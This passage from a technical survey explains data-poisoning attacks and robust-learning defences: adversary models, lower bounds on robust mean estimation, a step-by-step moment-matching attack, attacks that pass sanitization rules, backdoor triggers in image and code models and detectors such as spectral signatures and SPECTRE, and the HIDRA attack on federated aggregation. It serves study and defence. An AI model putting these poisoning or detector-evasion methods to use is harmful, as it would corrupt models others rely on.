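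An oblivious attacker who may delete half of all mail cannot defeat this test. It can delete all mail from half of the senders, but this only makes repeats more likely, and with a million senders the chance of a repeat is still at most 9 per cent. An attacker who sees the sample can defeat the test by deleting the repeats. With 10,000 senders, a sample of 600 messages contains only about 18 repeats, and the attacker may delete 300 messages. The remaining messages all come from different senders, as they most likely would if there were a million senders.

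Blanc and Valiant prove that estimating how many senders there are, out of at most N possible, takes about √N messages against the oblivious attacker and about N against the adaptive one, up to logarithmic factors. Letting the attacker see the data therefore squares the number of messages the provider needs. The degree D is only 2 here, so a large D does not explain the gap.

*The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) shows a smaller gap for a more common task, deciding whether the mean of a d-dimensional Gaussian is 0 or at least α away from 0. With clean data this takes about √d/α² points, far fewer than the d/α² needed to estimate the mean. The usual test measures the length of the sample average.

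If η and α are both close to 1/√d, the tester needs about d^1.5 points against an oblivious attacker and d² against an adaptive one, ignoring logarithmic factors. An attacker who sees the data therefore raises the requirement from n points to about n^(4/3), which is as many as estimating the mean takes. For d = 400 and a corruption rate near 5 per cent, the requirement rises from about 8,000 points to 160,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

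The reason is sampling error. Even if the true mean is 0, the inliers' average is a nonzero vector in some random direction. An attacker who sees the inliers can change the length of the overall average by adding outliers that lean towards or away from this direction, even though each outlier looks ordinary. An oblivious attacker has to guess the direction. In 400 dimensions, a guess is nearly perpendicular to it, with a cosine of about 1/√400, or 0.05. Canonne and colleagues note that the gap persists even if the adaptive attacker can only add points, so the power to delete points does not explain it.

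The tester must be designed to keep this advantage. An ordinary filter processes all the points together, so the outliers influence which inliers it removes, and the remaining inliers are no longer independent of the outliers. Canonne and colleagues avoid this by splitting the sample at random, using one part to find suspicious directions and removing points only from the other. But their method takes exponential time, and they give evidence that any fast tester needs about as many points against an oblivious attacker as against an adaptive one. For this task, hiding the data from the attacker therefore probably reduces the number of points needed only if the defender has unlimited computing power. For estimating the mean, it reduces that number by at most a constant factor, because about d/α² points are necessary and sufficient against either attacker.

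The gap can also be infinite. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) describes a task that a learner can solve with finitely many examples if an oblivious attacker adds outliers, but with no finite number if the attacker sees the data first. The examples can take infinitely many values, so D is infinite and the subsampling theorem does not apply. In practice, D is finite because computers store each number in a finite number of bits, though it may be very large.

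A learner that uses all its data at once may be vulnerable too. Deng and colleagues (2020) trained linear classifiers on artificial data in 20 trials for *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*. An attacker who saw the data raised the error in proportion to η, while three oblivious strategies had no consistent effect, though a better oblivious strategy might have done more. The paper also proves a gap between the two kinds of attacker for the Lasso, a regression method that selects a few relevant features. An attacker who sees the data can often make the Lasso select the wrong ones. Blanc, Lange and colleagues point out that subsampling would protect the Lasso in this setting.

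Hiding the data from the attacker therefore helps most when the owner has too little data to subsample and the learner depends on fine details of the sample, such as repeats. It helps little with the mean estimators and other algorithms based on averages.

### Choosing which examples to corrupt

An attacker who cannot read a data set may still be able to delete parts of it, for example by blocking all mail from one sender. A nasty-noise attacker can delete examples of its choice, whereas a malicious-noise attacker can overwrite only examples picked by chance. The subsampling theorem applies only to attackers with the same cost function, so it cannot be used to compare the two. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues therefore asked how much choosing the examples helps an attacker against fast learners.

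It is worth little if the learner has to succeed on every input distribution. Suppose a fast learner of this kind has an error of at most ε under malicious noise at rate η. Then some fast learner has an error of at most

1.01 · (ε(1 − η) + η)

under nasty noise at the same rate.

To see why, suppose a bank's messages make up 1 per cent of all mail, and an attacker replaces all of them in the training set with fakes. The training set is then the same as if the bank had never written to anyone and someone had only added the fakes. Since the learner works on every input distribution, its error on mail without the bank's messages is at most ε. Getting all of the bank's messages wrong as well would add at most η. Subsampling then extends the argument from attackers who delete by a fixed rule to attackers who have read the sample. If the original learner has the best possible error for fixed answers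 under malicious noise, η/(1 − η), then apart from the factor of 1.01 the bound is 2η, the best possible for fixed answers under nasty noise.

Making the learner more reliable was an unexpectedly hard step of the proof. The usual way is to train it on several batches of data and keep the classifier that does best on one further batch. Blanc, Huang and colleagues show that this can fail against a nasty attacker, who sees all the batches and can coordinate changes across them. Their learner instead keeps all the classifiers and picks one at random to answer. They prove that the classifiers' average error is very unlikely to be much higher than the error expected from a single batch.

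Many learners work only for one known input distribution, such as independent yes-or-no features. The argument about the bank doesn't apply to them, because they may fail on whatever mail the attacker leaves. Assuming one-way functions exist, Blanc, Huang and colleagues construct a class of rules for any factor r, however large. A fast learner can learn this class under malicious noise at some rate η, but no fast learner can learn it under nasty noise at rate η/r.

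### A key hidden in the labels

Each rule in this class labels two groups of inputs in different ways. On about half of the inputs, the value side, the labels come from a pseudorandom function, which no fast algorithm can predict without its key. The other inputs, the key side, are divided into blocks, and every input in a block has the same label, 0 or 1. The labels of the blocks, read in order, form a string of bits. The learner can compute the key from this string and a short seed, which it finds by trying every possibility. The strings belong to an error-correcting code and contain very few 1s.

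A nasty attacker takes every training example from a block labelled 1 and changes its label to 0. These examples are few enough to fit within the attacker's budget. Every label on the key side is then 0, whatever the key was, so a fast learner can only guess on the value side.

A malicious attacker cannot choose to overwrite the examples in those blocks. Genuine examples from every block keep arriving, and the attacker can only add false ones, so a block it has tampered with contains both labels. The learner can detect the conflict but not which label is right, so it treats the block's bit as missing. Spoiling a block takes about as many false examples as there are genuine ones, so the attacker can spoil only a limited number of blocks. The code lets the learner reduce the possible strings to a short list despite the missing bits. The learner then computes the key for each candidate and keeps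 the candidate whose key best predicts the labels on the value side.

The construction works at very low rates of corruption. In one case, nasty noise at a rate of about 0.0015 per cent defeats every fast learner, while a fast learner tolerates malicious noise at about 0.013 per cent, nearly nine times the rate. A larger ratio between the two requires even lower rates.

Hiding the data from the attacker would not help here. The learner succeeds even against the strong malicious attacker, who sees the whole sample and all the coin flips. The nasty attacker needs to know the rule but not the sample, because it could decide in advance to relabel everything in the blocks labelled 1. An oblivious attacker could do the same. The owner of such a data set should therefore restrict who can change or delete existing records, rather than who can read them.

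The gap exists only for fast learners, because brute-force search achieves error O(η) under either kind of noise. The signature construction against evasion used cryptography to make the attacker's problem infeasible, whereas here the attacker only changes some labels and it is the learner who faces an infeasible problem, predicting a pseudorandom function without its key.

### Learners that ignore contradictions

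The learner in this construction treats contradictory labels as a sign of tampering, but many learners ignore them. If someone adds two copies of a message to the training set, one labelled spam and one labelled genuine, their output does not change. This is true of any method that uses the labels only through averages of the label times some function of the input, because the two copies cancel when the labels are +1 and −1.

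For learners that ignore contradictions, choosing which examples to corrupt helps an attacker by at most a factor of two in the noise rate. Suppose a nasty attacker replaces message A with message B. A malicious attacker can achieve the same effect with two false examples, B and a copy of A with the opposite label, which cancels A. Blanc, Huang and colleagues use this to show how to convert any fast learner that ignores contradictions and tolerates malicious noise at rate η into a fast learner that tolerates nasty noise at any rate below η/2, with almost the same error.

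They also prove that the factor of two is unavoidable if one-way functions exist. The proof again hides a key in the labels, but the key side now makes up slightly more than a fraction η of the inputs. A nasty attacker with a rate slightly above η/2 can relabel half of the examples on the key side, so that each block contains equal numbers of 0s and 1s and reveals nothing. A malicious attacker at rate η can add slightly fewer false examples than there are genuine ones on that side, so the true labels keep a small overall majority, which is enough for the learner to recover the key.

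These classes exist only to prove the theorems. Blanc, Huang and colleagues leave open whether paying attention to contradictions helps a fast learner on any natural class of rules.

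## Errors that no known fast defence can remove

Fast learners also appear to do worse than slow ones at estimating the mean of a Gaussian, a far more natural task than learning a class of rules built to hide a key. Under strong contamination, an estimator with unlimited time reaches an error of O(η), while the filter and the other known fast algorithms reach only O(η√log(1/η)).

### A shift that the variance does not show

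In the earlier 400-dimensional example, an attacker hid a shift of 0.12 by placing 5 per cent of the points 2.4 above the true mean along some direction v and deleting inliers from both ends. If the attacker instead deletes only the lowest 5 per cent of the points along v, the sample mean rises by another 0.10 and ends up 0.22 too high. The variance along v is then 1.02. A clean sample of 160,000 points shows larger deviations than this by chance, so the filter stops and returns the sample mean. A learner who knew v could instead take the median along it, which would be off by only 0.13.

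The attack does change the third moment along v, which is the average cube of a point's signed distance from the mean in that direction. This moment is 0 for a Gaussian and about 0.48 here. But a learner that isn't given v has to look for the change in the third moments of all 400 coordinates, a table with 400³ = 64 million entries. A typical direction has coordinates of about 1/20, so a typical entry changes by only 0.48/20³, or 0.00006. Detecting that change in a single entry would take roughly 300 million points.

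A learner can do better by combining the entries. The attacker can respond by arranging the corrupted points so that the third moment also looks normal, and then the fourth. Checking each further moment takes the learner much more computation, but it reduces the shift the attacker can hide.

### The theorem

Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, quantified this trade-off for statistical query algorithms. Such an algorithm chooses a function with values between −1 and 1 and receives the function's average over the data source, correct to within a tolerance τ. Estimating the average this accurately from real data takes about 1/τ² examples. The filter can be run using only such queries, and so can most standard methods that rely on eigenvectors, moments or local search.

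Let M be a whole number no larger than a small constant times √log(1/η), and let d be at least a fixed power of log(1/η). The attacker may replace the Gaussian source with any distribution within total variation distance η. Then every statistical query algorithm that estimates the mean to within

O(η√log(1/η)/M²)

needs either 2^(Ω(d^(1/12))) queries or a query with a tolerance finer than O(d)^(−M/6), which corresponds to about d^(M/3) examples.

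An error of O(η) requires M to be about the fourth root of log(1/η). The computation needed is then at least d^(Ω(log^(1/4)(1/η))), which is super-polynomial because no fixed power of d and 1/η bounds it for every η. The same paper gives an algorithm that reaches O(η) in time d^(O(√log(1/η))) times a factor that depends only on η.

These exponents grow very slowly. The fourth root of ln(1/η) is 1.5 at a corruption rate of 1 per cent and 1.9 at one in a million, so for any fixed η the resources required are an ordinary power of d. The bound on the number of queries is also weak at realistic sizes. If the hidden constant is 1, then 2^(d^(1/12)) is about 3 for d = 400 and 9 for d = 1,000,000. The theorem describes how the resources required grow asymptotically and gives no useful figure for a data set of ordinary size.

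### Hiding a direction

The proof starts in one dimension, along v, where the source is a Gaussian with mean δ. The attacker wants to change this distribution so that its first M moments equal those of a Gaussian with mean 0. To do this, the attacker adds a polynomial p of degree M to the density between −C and C and leaves the rest unchanged. The M moment conditions and the requirement that the total probability stays 1 determine p.

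To cancel a mean of δ by moving probability a distance of about C, the attacker must move about δ/C of it. Matching M moments makes the polynomial wavier and raises this amount to about δM²/C. The attacker can move at most about η, so δ can be about ηC/M². A wider interval would allow a larger shift, but C cannot be much larger than √log(1/δ), because beyond that distance the Gaussian density is so low that subtracting probability would make it negative. Substituting this limit for C in ηC/M² gives the error in the theorem.

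In d dimensions, the attacker changes only the position along v and leaves every perpendicular direction Gaussian. The average of any product of up to M coordinates then exactly matches that of a standard Gaussian, because it depends on the distribution along v only through its first M moments, which also match. The data therefore appears to have mean 0 and a clean covariance matrix, even though the true mean is δ away from 0.

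A learner could instead try many directions, looking for one along which the data are not Gaussian. This fails because a wrong direction shows almost nothing. Two random directions in 400 dimensions have a cosine of about 0.05, so projecting the data onto a wrong direction v′ mixes a little of the position along v with a great deal of Gaussian noise. Diakonikolas and colleagues measure the distance from a Gaussian by the chi-squared divergence, the average squared relative difference between two densities. They prove that

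divergence along v′ ≤ (v·v′)^(2(M+1)) × divergence along v.

With three matched moments and a cosine of 0.05, the factor is 0.05⁸, or about 4 × 10⁻¹¹. The noise blurs a distribution's finer features most and its low moments least, and the attacker has already matched the low moments to those of a normal distribution.

The learner also has too many directions to try. For any constant c below ½, there are 2^(Ω(d^c)) directions whose pairwise cosines are all at most about d^(c−½). If the secret direction is one of these, the answer to a query computed under a standard Gaussian is within the tolerance for nearly all of them. Each query therefore rules out only a few candidates, and the learner needs exponentially many queries to find the right one.

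The slower algorithm avoids this search by computing the tables of moments whose order is at most a constant times √log(1/η). If a table differs from that of a Gaussian, the algorithm finds a polynomial of the coordinates whose average is too large and removes the points responsible, as the filter does with the variance. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that if this many moments match along a direction, the mean along it is off by at most O(η). A few directions may still fail the test, and the algorithm searches these exhaustively.

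### The limit as a method of attack

The theorem is about learners, but an attacker can also use the construction in its proof. The following attack is an inference from that construction, not a published theorem. The attacker knows the true mean μ and chooses the number of moments M.

1. Pick a random direction v and let c be the point at distance δ from μ for which μ = c + δv.
2. Solve a small system of linear equations for the polynomial p.
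3. Compute each arriving example's position along v, measured from c. Where p is negative, replace the example with a probability equal to |p| divided by the source's density at that position.
4. For each replacement, draw a new position from the region where p is positive, and leave the perpendicular directions unchanged.

On average, the attacker replaces at most a fraction η of the examples. At a corruption rate of 1 per cent, a simple program needs about 100 tries to draw each new position, so corrupting a million examples in 400 dimensions should take seconds on a laptop.

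The learners covered by the theorem cannot distinguish the corrupted data from clean data drawn from a Gaussian centred at c. Any of them that is accurate on clean data will therefore output c, which is wrong by δ. A learner with unlimited time would check every direction, find the secret direction v and reduce the error to O(η).

This attack takes much less computation than the fast attack on √n examples, which has to retrain the learner an enormous number of times. Here the attacker never runs the learner, and the same corrupted data set works against the whole class. The attacker also doesn't need to see the sample in advance, because the construction only changes the source. Neither hiding the data nor assuming that the attacker has limited computing power would help.

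The damage is small, however, because the filter's guarantee still holds and the attacker cannot push the error above O(η√log(1/η)). In the example at the start, the error was 0.22 instead of 0.13. A larger M defeats learners that have more time, but the attacker must then accept a smaller δ.

### If the attacker can only add points

The construction depends on deleting inliers. An attacker who can only add outliers can shift the mean much less without being detected, because the inliers keep their full variance. The inliers make up a share 1 − η of the data and contribute at least 1 − η to the variance, so the outliers can contribute at most about η if the total is to stay at 1. Outliers at distance r contribute about ηr², so they must lie within a distance of about 1 and can shift the mean by only about η. At a corruption rate of 5 per cent, that shift is 0.05, compared with 0.22 for an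 attacker who also deletes inliers.

*Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) uses this weakness to give a polynomial-time algorithm with error O(η). The algorithm withstands Huber contamination, and even an attacker who sees the inliers before adding points. The ordinary filter cannot reach this error because it examines one direction at a time, and along a single direction an inlier may well lie √(2 log(1/η)) from the mean. The new algorithm examines about log(1/η) perpendicular directions together.

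Suppose there are k such directions and the variance exceeds 1 by 10η in each of them. The outliers must supply this excess, so their squared distance from the mean, measured over these k directions, averages about 10k. For inliers the average is k, and once k is at least log(1/η), only about a fraction η of them exceed a few times k. Many outliers are therefore farther from the mean than most inliers, and the algorithm can remove them. It stops when fewer than k directions have a large excess. It searches those directions exhaustively, which takes time exponential in k but only polynomial in 1/η. In all other directions, the sample mean is accurate to O(η) by the certificate lemma.

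With enough time and data, the error of this algorithm approaches about 1.8η. The two-Gaussian argument gives a lower limit of about 1.25η, so even the constant is nearly the best possible. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination*, reduced the running time to almost linear in the size of the data. They also gave the first polynomial-time algorithm with the best possible order of error for linear regression with Gaussian inputs. They point out that the 2016 lower bound already holds for total variation contamination, in which the attacker deletes without seeing the sample. The mean is therefore hard to estimate quickly because the attacker can delete data, whether or not it can see the sample.

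### Gaps in the amount of data

For some tasks, a fast learner can match the accuracy of a slow one but needs more data. Suppose the task is to estimate a mean with d coordinates, only k of which are nonzero, as when a treatment affects 100 of 100,000 measured genes. For a fixed accuracy, even with some outliers, a learner with unlimited time needs about k log d examples, or 1,200 here. The known fast robust algorithms need about k² log d, or 115,000. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that, at corruption rates that fall only slowly as k grows, a statistical query algorithm must either use nearly k² examples or take a super-polynomial number of steps.

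In this case the attacker only has to match the first moment, and can do so just by adding points. If the mean has length 1, each of its k = 100 nonzero coordinates is about 1/√k = 0.1, and detecting a change of 0.1 takes on the order of 100 examples. The attacker cancels these coordinates by adding outliers on the opposite side. This leaves extra variance along the direction of the mean, which adds entries of order 1/k = 0.01 to the covariance matrix. Detecting those takes on the order of 10,000 examples.

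This class of learners therefore needs the extra data under Huber contamination too, but it can avoid the extra error. *Robust Sparse Estimation for Gaussians with Optimal Error under Huber Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2024) gives a fast algorithm that reaches error O(η) with about k²/η² examples, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Covariance estimation has a similar gap. When 10 per cent of the data is corrupted in 400 dimensions, a slow learner needs about 400 examples and the best fast algorithm needs about 2,000, ignoring constants. Diakonikolas and colleagues found this algorithm and show that lower bounds for restricted classes of algorithms nearly match the number of examples it needs.

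| Task | Any learner | Best known fast learner | Limit for restricted classes of fast learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mean, attacker adds and deletes: error | η | η√log(1/η) | Close to η√log(1/η) |
| Gaussian mean, attacker only adds: error | η | η | η |
| Mean with k nonzero coordinates: examples | k log d | k² log d | Nearly k² |
| Covariance to within 10 per cent: examples | d | η²d² + d | About η²d² + d |

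The table omits constants, and the last row also omits very small powers of d.

### How strong the evidence is

A statistical query bound needs no unproven assumption, but it covers only algorithms that use the data only through averages. NP-hardness, the usual tool for ruling out all fast algorithms, is poorly suited here because it concerns the worst possible input, whereas these data come from a random source. The statistical query model also allows answers to be wrong in the most unhelpful way that the tolerance permits, while the errors in a real sample are random.

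Other lower bounds apply to algorithms that work with actual samples. A *low-degree test* computes a polynomial of all the numbers in the sample and compares it with a threshold. By definition, the polynomial's average must differ clearly between clean and corrupted data, relative to its spread. For the hidden-direction problem, bounds for these tests are equivalent to statistical query bounds. *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2025) removes the requirement about averages and allows any low-degree polynomial with any threshold. If the first m moments match and the sample has fewer than about d^(m/4) points, the probability that such a test reports corruption differs by at most 0.11 between the two cases. A test that reaches this limit is right about 56 per cent of the time when the cases are equally likely. The theorem implies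 that these methods need about d^(M/4) examples to estimate a mean to within η√log(1/η)/M², while a slow learner needs about d.

The new bound also shows that the older ones were too high. Statistical query and low-degree bounds put the requirement near d^(m/2) points, but Diakonikolas and colleagues found a distribution with m matched moments that a polynomial of degree about log d can detect from roughly d^(m/4). For d = 400 and m = 8, this lowers the requirement from about 26 billion points to 160,000, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of points needed still rises with every matched moment, but the exact exponent depends on which algorithms one considers.

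Sum-of-squares algorithms, another class, use a hierarchy of increasingly powerful convex programs. *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2024) proves that if k − 1 moments match and there are noticeably fewer than d^(k/2) points, programs up to a slowly growing level of the hierarchy cannot rule out a hidden direction, even in purely Gaussian data. The paper uses this result to derive limits for several problems in robust statistics.

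Three papers from 2026 extend the construction to new tasks. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* uses a different contamination model and finds that the exponent of d in the required sample size grows roughly like (η/δ)² when the learner has to detect a shift of δ. Halving the permitted error therefore raises the required sample size to roughly its fourth power. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* applies the construction to regression, and *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* applies it to regions that should contain the true mean with a stated probability.

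All these classes of algorithms are known to fail on some problems that other algorithms solve quickly. The oldest example is learning a parity, a function that is 1 when the number of 1s among certain secret bits is odd and 0 otherwise. Without noise, each data point gives a linear equation, and Gaussian elimination solves the system quickly, even though the problem is hard for statistical query, low-degree and sum-of-squares algorithms.

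In 2021 two groups found a second exception, which involves a hidden direction. In *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering*, Zadik, Song and colleagues (2021) considered data that are always exactly +1 or −1 along a secret direction v and Gaussian in all other directions. The mean, variance and third moment along v match those of a Gaussian. Under the low-degree bound, finding v in 400 dimensions would take about 160,000 points, but their algorithm finds it from 401.

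Diakonikolas and Kane (2021), in *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction*, independently proposed a very similar method. For any d + 1 points in d dimensions, some weighted sum of the points is zero, with weights that are not all zero. The same weighted sum of their positions along v, which are whole numbers, is therefore also zero. The LLL algorithm, a standard method for finding short vectors in a lattice, can recover these positions from the weights. Solving a system of linear equations then gives v.

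This does not contradict the theorem of 2016, which assumes that the distribution along v has a finite chi-squared divergence from a Gaussian. For isolated values the divergence is infinite, so the theorem does not apply. The lattice method is also very sensitive to noise. With 2d points, Diakonikolas and Kane's version tolerates errors of about 2^(−Ω(d)) in the positions, which for d = 400 is around 10⁻¹²⁰ if the constant is 1. Ordinary computer arithmetic, with about 16 significant digits, would introduce too much error.

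An attacker on a mean estimator has no reason to use isolated values. The polynomial construction gives a smooth density along v, so there are no whole numbers for the lattice method to find. Gaussian elimination and lattice reduction both depend on exact algebraic structure that the corrupted data lack, so a fast learner that withstood this attack would need a different idea from either.

Cryptography provides some evidence that no fast algorithm of any kind can remove these errors. Zadik and colleagues cite a proof by Bruna and colleagues that a noisy version of one of these hidden-direction problems is hard if certain lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers, as cryptographers widely believe. But in that problem the data lie in thin, evenly spaced layers along the hidden direction, so the proof does not directly cover the smooth distribution that hides a shifted mean.

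## Defences tested against attacks designed for them

An attacker gains little by matching the moments of a Gaussian, but attackers have done far more damage in tests on real data. Real inliers are rarely Gaussian, and the program that runs often differs from the algorithm in the theorem.

### Certified bounds for one data set

A defence that survives every known attack may still fail against a new one. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore calculated an upper limit on the damage any attack could do to a given data set. Their attacker sees n clean examples and adds ηn more. The defender discards outliers by two rules, then trains a support vector machine on the rest. One rule removes points too far from the mean of their class. The other projects all points onto the line through the two class means and removes those that land too far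 from their own class's mean.

To find the limit, consider any fixed classifier w. The attacker can raise its loss most by adding ηn copies of the one permitted point that w handles worst. Dividing the total loss by n gives at most

(average loss of w on the clean data) + η × (largest loss of w on any permitted point).

Training picks the classifier with the lowest total loss, so the trained classifier's total loss cannot exceed this value for any choice of w. The researchers search for the w that gives the smallest bound by alternating between finding the worst permitted point for the current w and adjusting w to handle it. The points they find also form a real attack, which shows how close the bound is to the true worst-case loss. Every wrong answer has a hinge loss of at least 1, so a bound on the average loss also bounds the error rate.

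The bound relies on two approximations: that performance on the training data carries over to fresh data, and that the two rules do not discard important clean examples.

In the first tests, the defender knew the true centroids of the clean data, which no real defender does. The attacker could add 30 per cent more points to a set of 13,007 handwritten 1s and 7s, or to a set of 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. The certified error was at most 7 per cent for the digits and 10 per cent for the photographs, and no attack the researchers tried raised the error above 4 per cent. For the digits, the bound implies that some classifier has a loss below 0.07/0.3, or about 0.23, on every point the defence permits. With a loss that low, the classifier labels all of these points correctly, so the attacker cannot add any that would harm it.

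Film reviews were much easier to attack. The IMDB data set has 25,000 reviews and 89,527 word features, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is favourable. Adding 3 per cent poisoned data raised the error from 12 to 23 per cent, although the defender again knew the true centroids. With so many features, a poisoned point can stay within the permitted distance of its centroid and still have a large loss.

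Steinhardt and colleagues then had the defender calculate the centroids from the poisoned data. Both image sets remained safe when the attacker added up to 5 per cent outliers. At 30 per cent, the outliers shifted the centroids, which were ordinary means, and so shifted the region that the rules permit. The error rose from 1 to 40 per cent on the digits and from 1 to 22 per cent on the photographs.

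The method needs the clean data, so it can help someone choose a defence but cannot certify a model already trained on suspect data. It also requires a convex loss, so it does not apply to neural networks.

### Attacks that pass the cleaning rules

A year later, the same researchers tested five common cleaning rules against attacks designed to pass them, in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018). Two were the centroid rules. The other three remove, respectively, points far from their nearest neighbours, points that a first trained model fits badly, and points outside the few directions that hold most of the variance. Each rule discarded 5 per cent of every class, while the attacker could add at most 3 per cent.

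With 3 per cent of added data, the attacks raised the error from 3 to 24 per cent on the Enron emails and from 12 to 29 per cent on the film reviews, whichever rule the defender used. Older attacks, designed without regard to defences, failed against the same rules. One of the new attacks raised the Enron error to 13 per cent with only 1 per cent of added data. With 3 per cent, the same attack raised the error on the dogs and fish to 8 per cent but had no appreciable effect on the digits, in line with the certified bounds.

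The rules that compare a point with its neighbours, or with a model fitted to all the data, fail because the attacker places similar outliers close together, which makes each one look normal. Koh and colleagues proved that bunching the outliers does not weaken an attack on a linear classifier. The centroid rules are harder to mislead, but on text they accept points from too large a region. Stronger regularisation limits the influence of any one example, but it can increase the damage from an attack, because the model becomes less able to fit the outliers without changing its other predictions.

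The 3 per cent of added data increased the error by 21 percentage points, whereas a brute-force learner with enough data would lose only about three. A support vector machine minimises the hinge loss rather than the number of mistakes, and one outlier's hinge loss can be much larger than 1, so one outlier can outweigh many genuine emails. There were also fewer emails than features, too few to guarantee a loss of only about three points. The five rules did not include *Sever*, which did well on these emails in its own tests.

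These attackers had advantages that a real one might lack. They knew the clean training data, the defender's procedure and the test set.

### Backdoors inside a network's features

A backdoor leaves the error on ordinary inputs unchanged, so a defence that protects average accuracy may miss it. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) added mislabelled images with a small mark, such as one coloured pixel, to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 for each of ten labels. Adding 250 of these images was often enough to make a network misclassify more than 90 per cent of test images with that mark, while its accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 92 to 93 per cent. Tran and colleagues also tried robust training methods of the same type as Sever, but these did not reliably find the poisoned images.

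They had more success with the network's internal features. A trained network converts each image into a vector of features before choosing a label. The mark almost determines the label in the poisoned data, so amplifying it helps the network fit the training labels. The poisoned images may then lie far from the genuine ones in feature space, even if their raw pixels are similar.

For each label, the defence, called spectral signatures, finds the direction of largest variance among the feature vectors of the images with that label. It removes the images farthest out along this direction, 1.5 times as many as the defender expects to be poisoned. After doing this for every label, it trains a new network on the remaining images.

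The method assumes that the two groups are well separated. If both have variance at most σ² in every direction, it provably works when the distance D between their means satisfies

D² ≥ 6σ²/η,

where η is the poisoned share of that label. As with the filter, the poisoned group adds about ηD² to the variance, which must stand out against the natural variance. At η = 5 per cent, the means must be about 11σ apart.

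In most of the tests, the defence removed all or nearly all of the poisoned images. In the worst of the main results, 57 of 250 remained, but the retrained network misclassified only 2 per cent of marked images, compared with 1.2 per cent for a network trained on clean data. With η set at 5 per cent, the defence discards 375 images per label, or 3,750 altogether, to find the 250 poisoned ones. Discarding them did not noticeably reduce accuracy.

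### Making a weak signature visible

The required separation grows as the number of poisoned images falls. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found that the defence failed when the attacker used between about 64 and 256 images. Without a defence, an attack with 125 poisoned images succeeded on 63 per cent of marked test images. In this range the defence discarded genuine images and left the poisoned ones, so the backdoor worked better than it did with no defence. Attacks with two or three different marks could also evade the defence at higher rates.

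The features of genuine images vary far more in some directions than in others. Poisoned images can be distinct along a direction in which genuine images hardly vary, and still add less variance there than genuine images have in other directions. The direction of largest variance is then unrelated to the attack.

SPECTRE corrects for this by rescaling the features so that the genuine images have variance 1 in every direction. To do so, it estimates the covariance of the genuine images alone from the poisoned data, using the robust covariance filter of 2017. It then applies quantum entropy scoring to the images. With 250 images and two marks, scoring along the top direction alone left 97 poisoned images in the data, while quantum entropy scoring left 30. Against the single-pixel attack, SPECTRE removed the backdoor at every number of poisoned images tested.

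The defender needs a robust estimate of the covariance, because rescaling by the ordinary covariance of all the data makes the total variance exactly 1 in every direction, so no direction stands out. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) uses this to construct a case in which filtering can only increase the poisoned share of the data.

The theorem behind the covariance estimate assumes that the genuine features are Gaussian and that the sample has about d²/η² points. The network in these tests produces 4,096 features, so at η = 5 per cent the theorem requires nearly seven billion images per label. The tests had 5,000. SPECTRE therefore keeps only the directions with the largest variance, but by the same formula 5,000 images are enough for only about three directions, ignoring constants and logarithms. Keeping too few directions can lose the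 signature, and keeping 60 made the method fail completely in one test. Hayase and colleagues choose the number with a further algorithm, which works well in their experiments but which the theorem does not cover.

Attackers can also avoid creating the separation. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned images with no visible mark and apparently correct labels. The researchers gave the spectral defence the label under attack and let it flag 135 images, enough to include all 100 poisoned ones. For most pairs of labels it found none of them, because the features of the poisoned and clean images barely differed. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE on a backdoor in data condensed into a small synthetic training set. SPECTRE worked on some data sets but failed on CIFAR-10, and the researchers judged it unreliable against this attack.

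The problem affects models of program code as well as images. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to code models, and every attack in it succeeded 100 per cent of the time, even with only 1 per cent of the data poisoned.

### Running a filter on blocks of coordinates

In *federated learning*, many devices, called clients, train a shared model on their own data. Each sends its changes to a server as a vector with one number per parameter, and the server averages the vectors. A malicious client can send any vector, so the server faces the same problem as a statistician estimating a mean under strong contamination.

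The filter should solve it, but these vectors are very long. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) estimates that finding the direction of largest variance takes 150 seconds on one processor core for 10,000 coordinates. The time grows with the cube of the length, so for a small image network with 1.7 million parameters it would take about 23 years. Practical versions therefore cut the vectors into blocks of 1,000 coordinates and run the filter on each block separately.

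The filter's guarantee still holds within each block, where the attacker can cause an error proportional to √η. But the errors in different blocks are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add. With c blocks, the total error is √c times the error in one block, or about 41 times for 1,700 blocks. Since c is proportional to the number of parameters d, the total error grows like √(ηd), as it does for the coordinate-wise median.

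Choudhary and colleagues designed an attack, HIDRA, that keeps the variance in every block just below the filter's threshold ξ, so the filter removes nothing. They prove that the resulting error is at least

√(ηc · ξ/(η + (1 − η)²)).

The measured damage matched this formula almost exactly and was within a constant factor, ignoring logarithms, of the most that any attack could do. A filter on the whole vector would have caught the attack, because the outliers add about 1,700 times as much variance along their combined direction as within one block, by the same ηD² calculation as before.

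The tests used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 94 to 7 per cent. It fell by 70 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and by 62 on CIFAR-10. Earlier attacks had lowered accuracy by less than five points under the same defence. When the malicious clients knew only their own data, accuracy fell by 86, 65 and 26 points respectively. When only 5 per cent of clients were malicious, accuracy on the clothing images still fell by more than 70 points.

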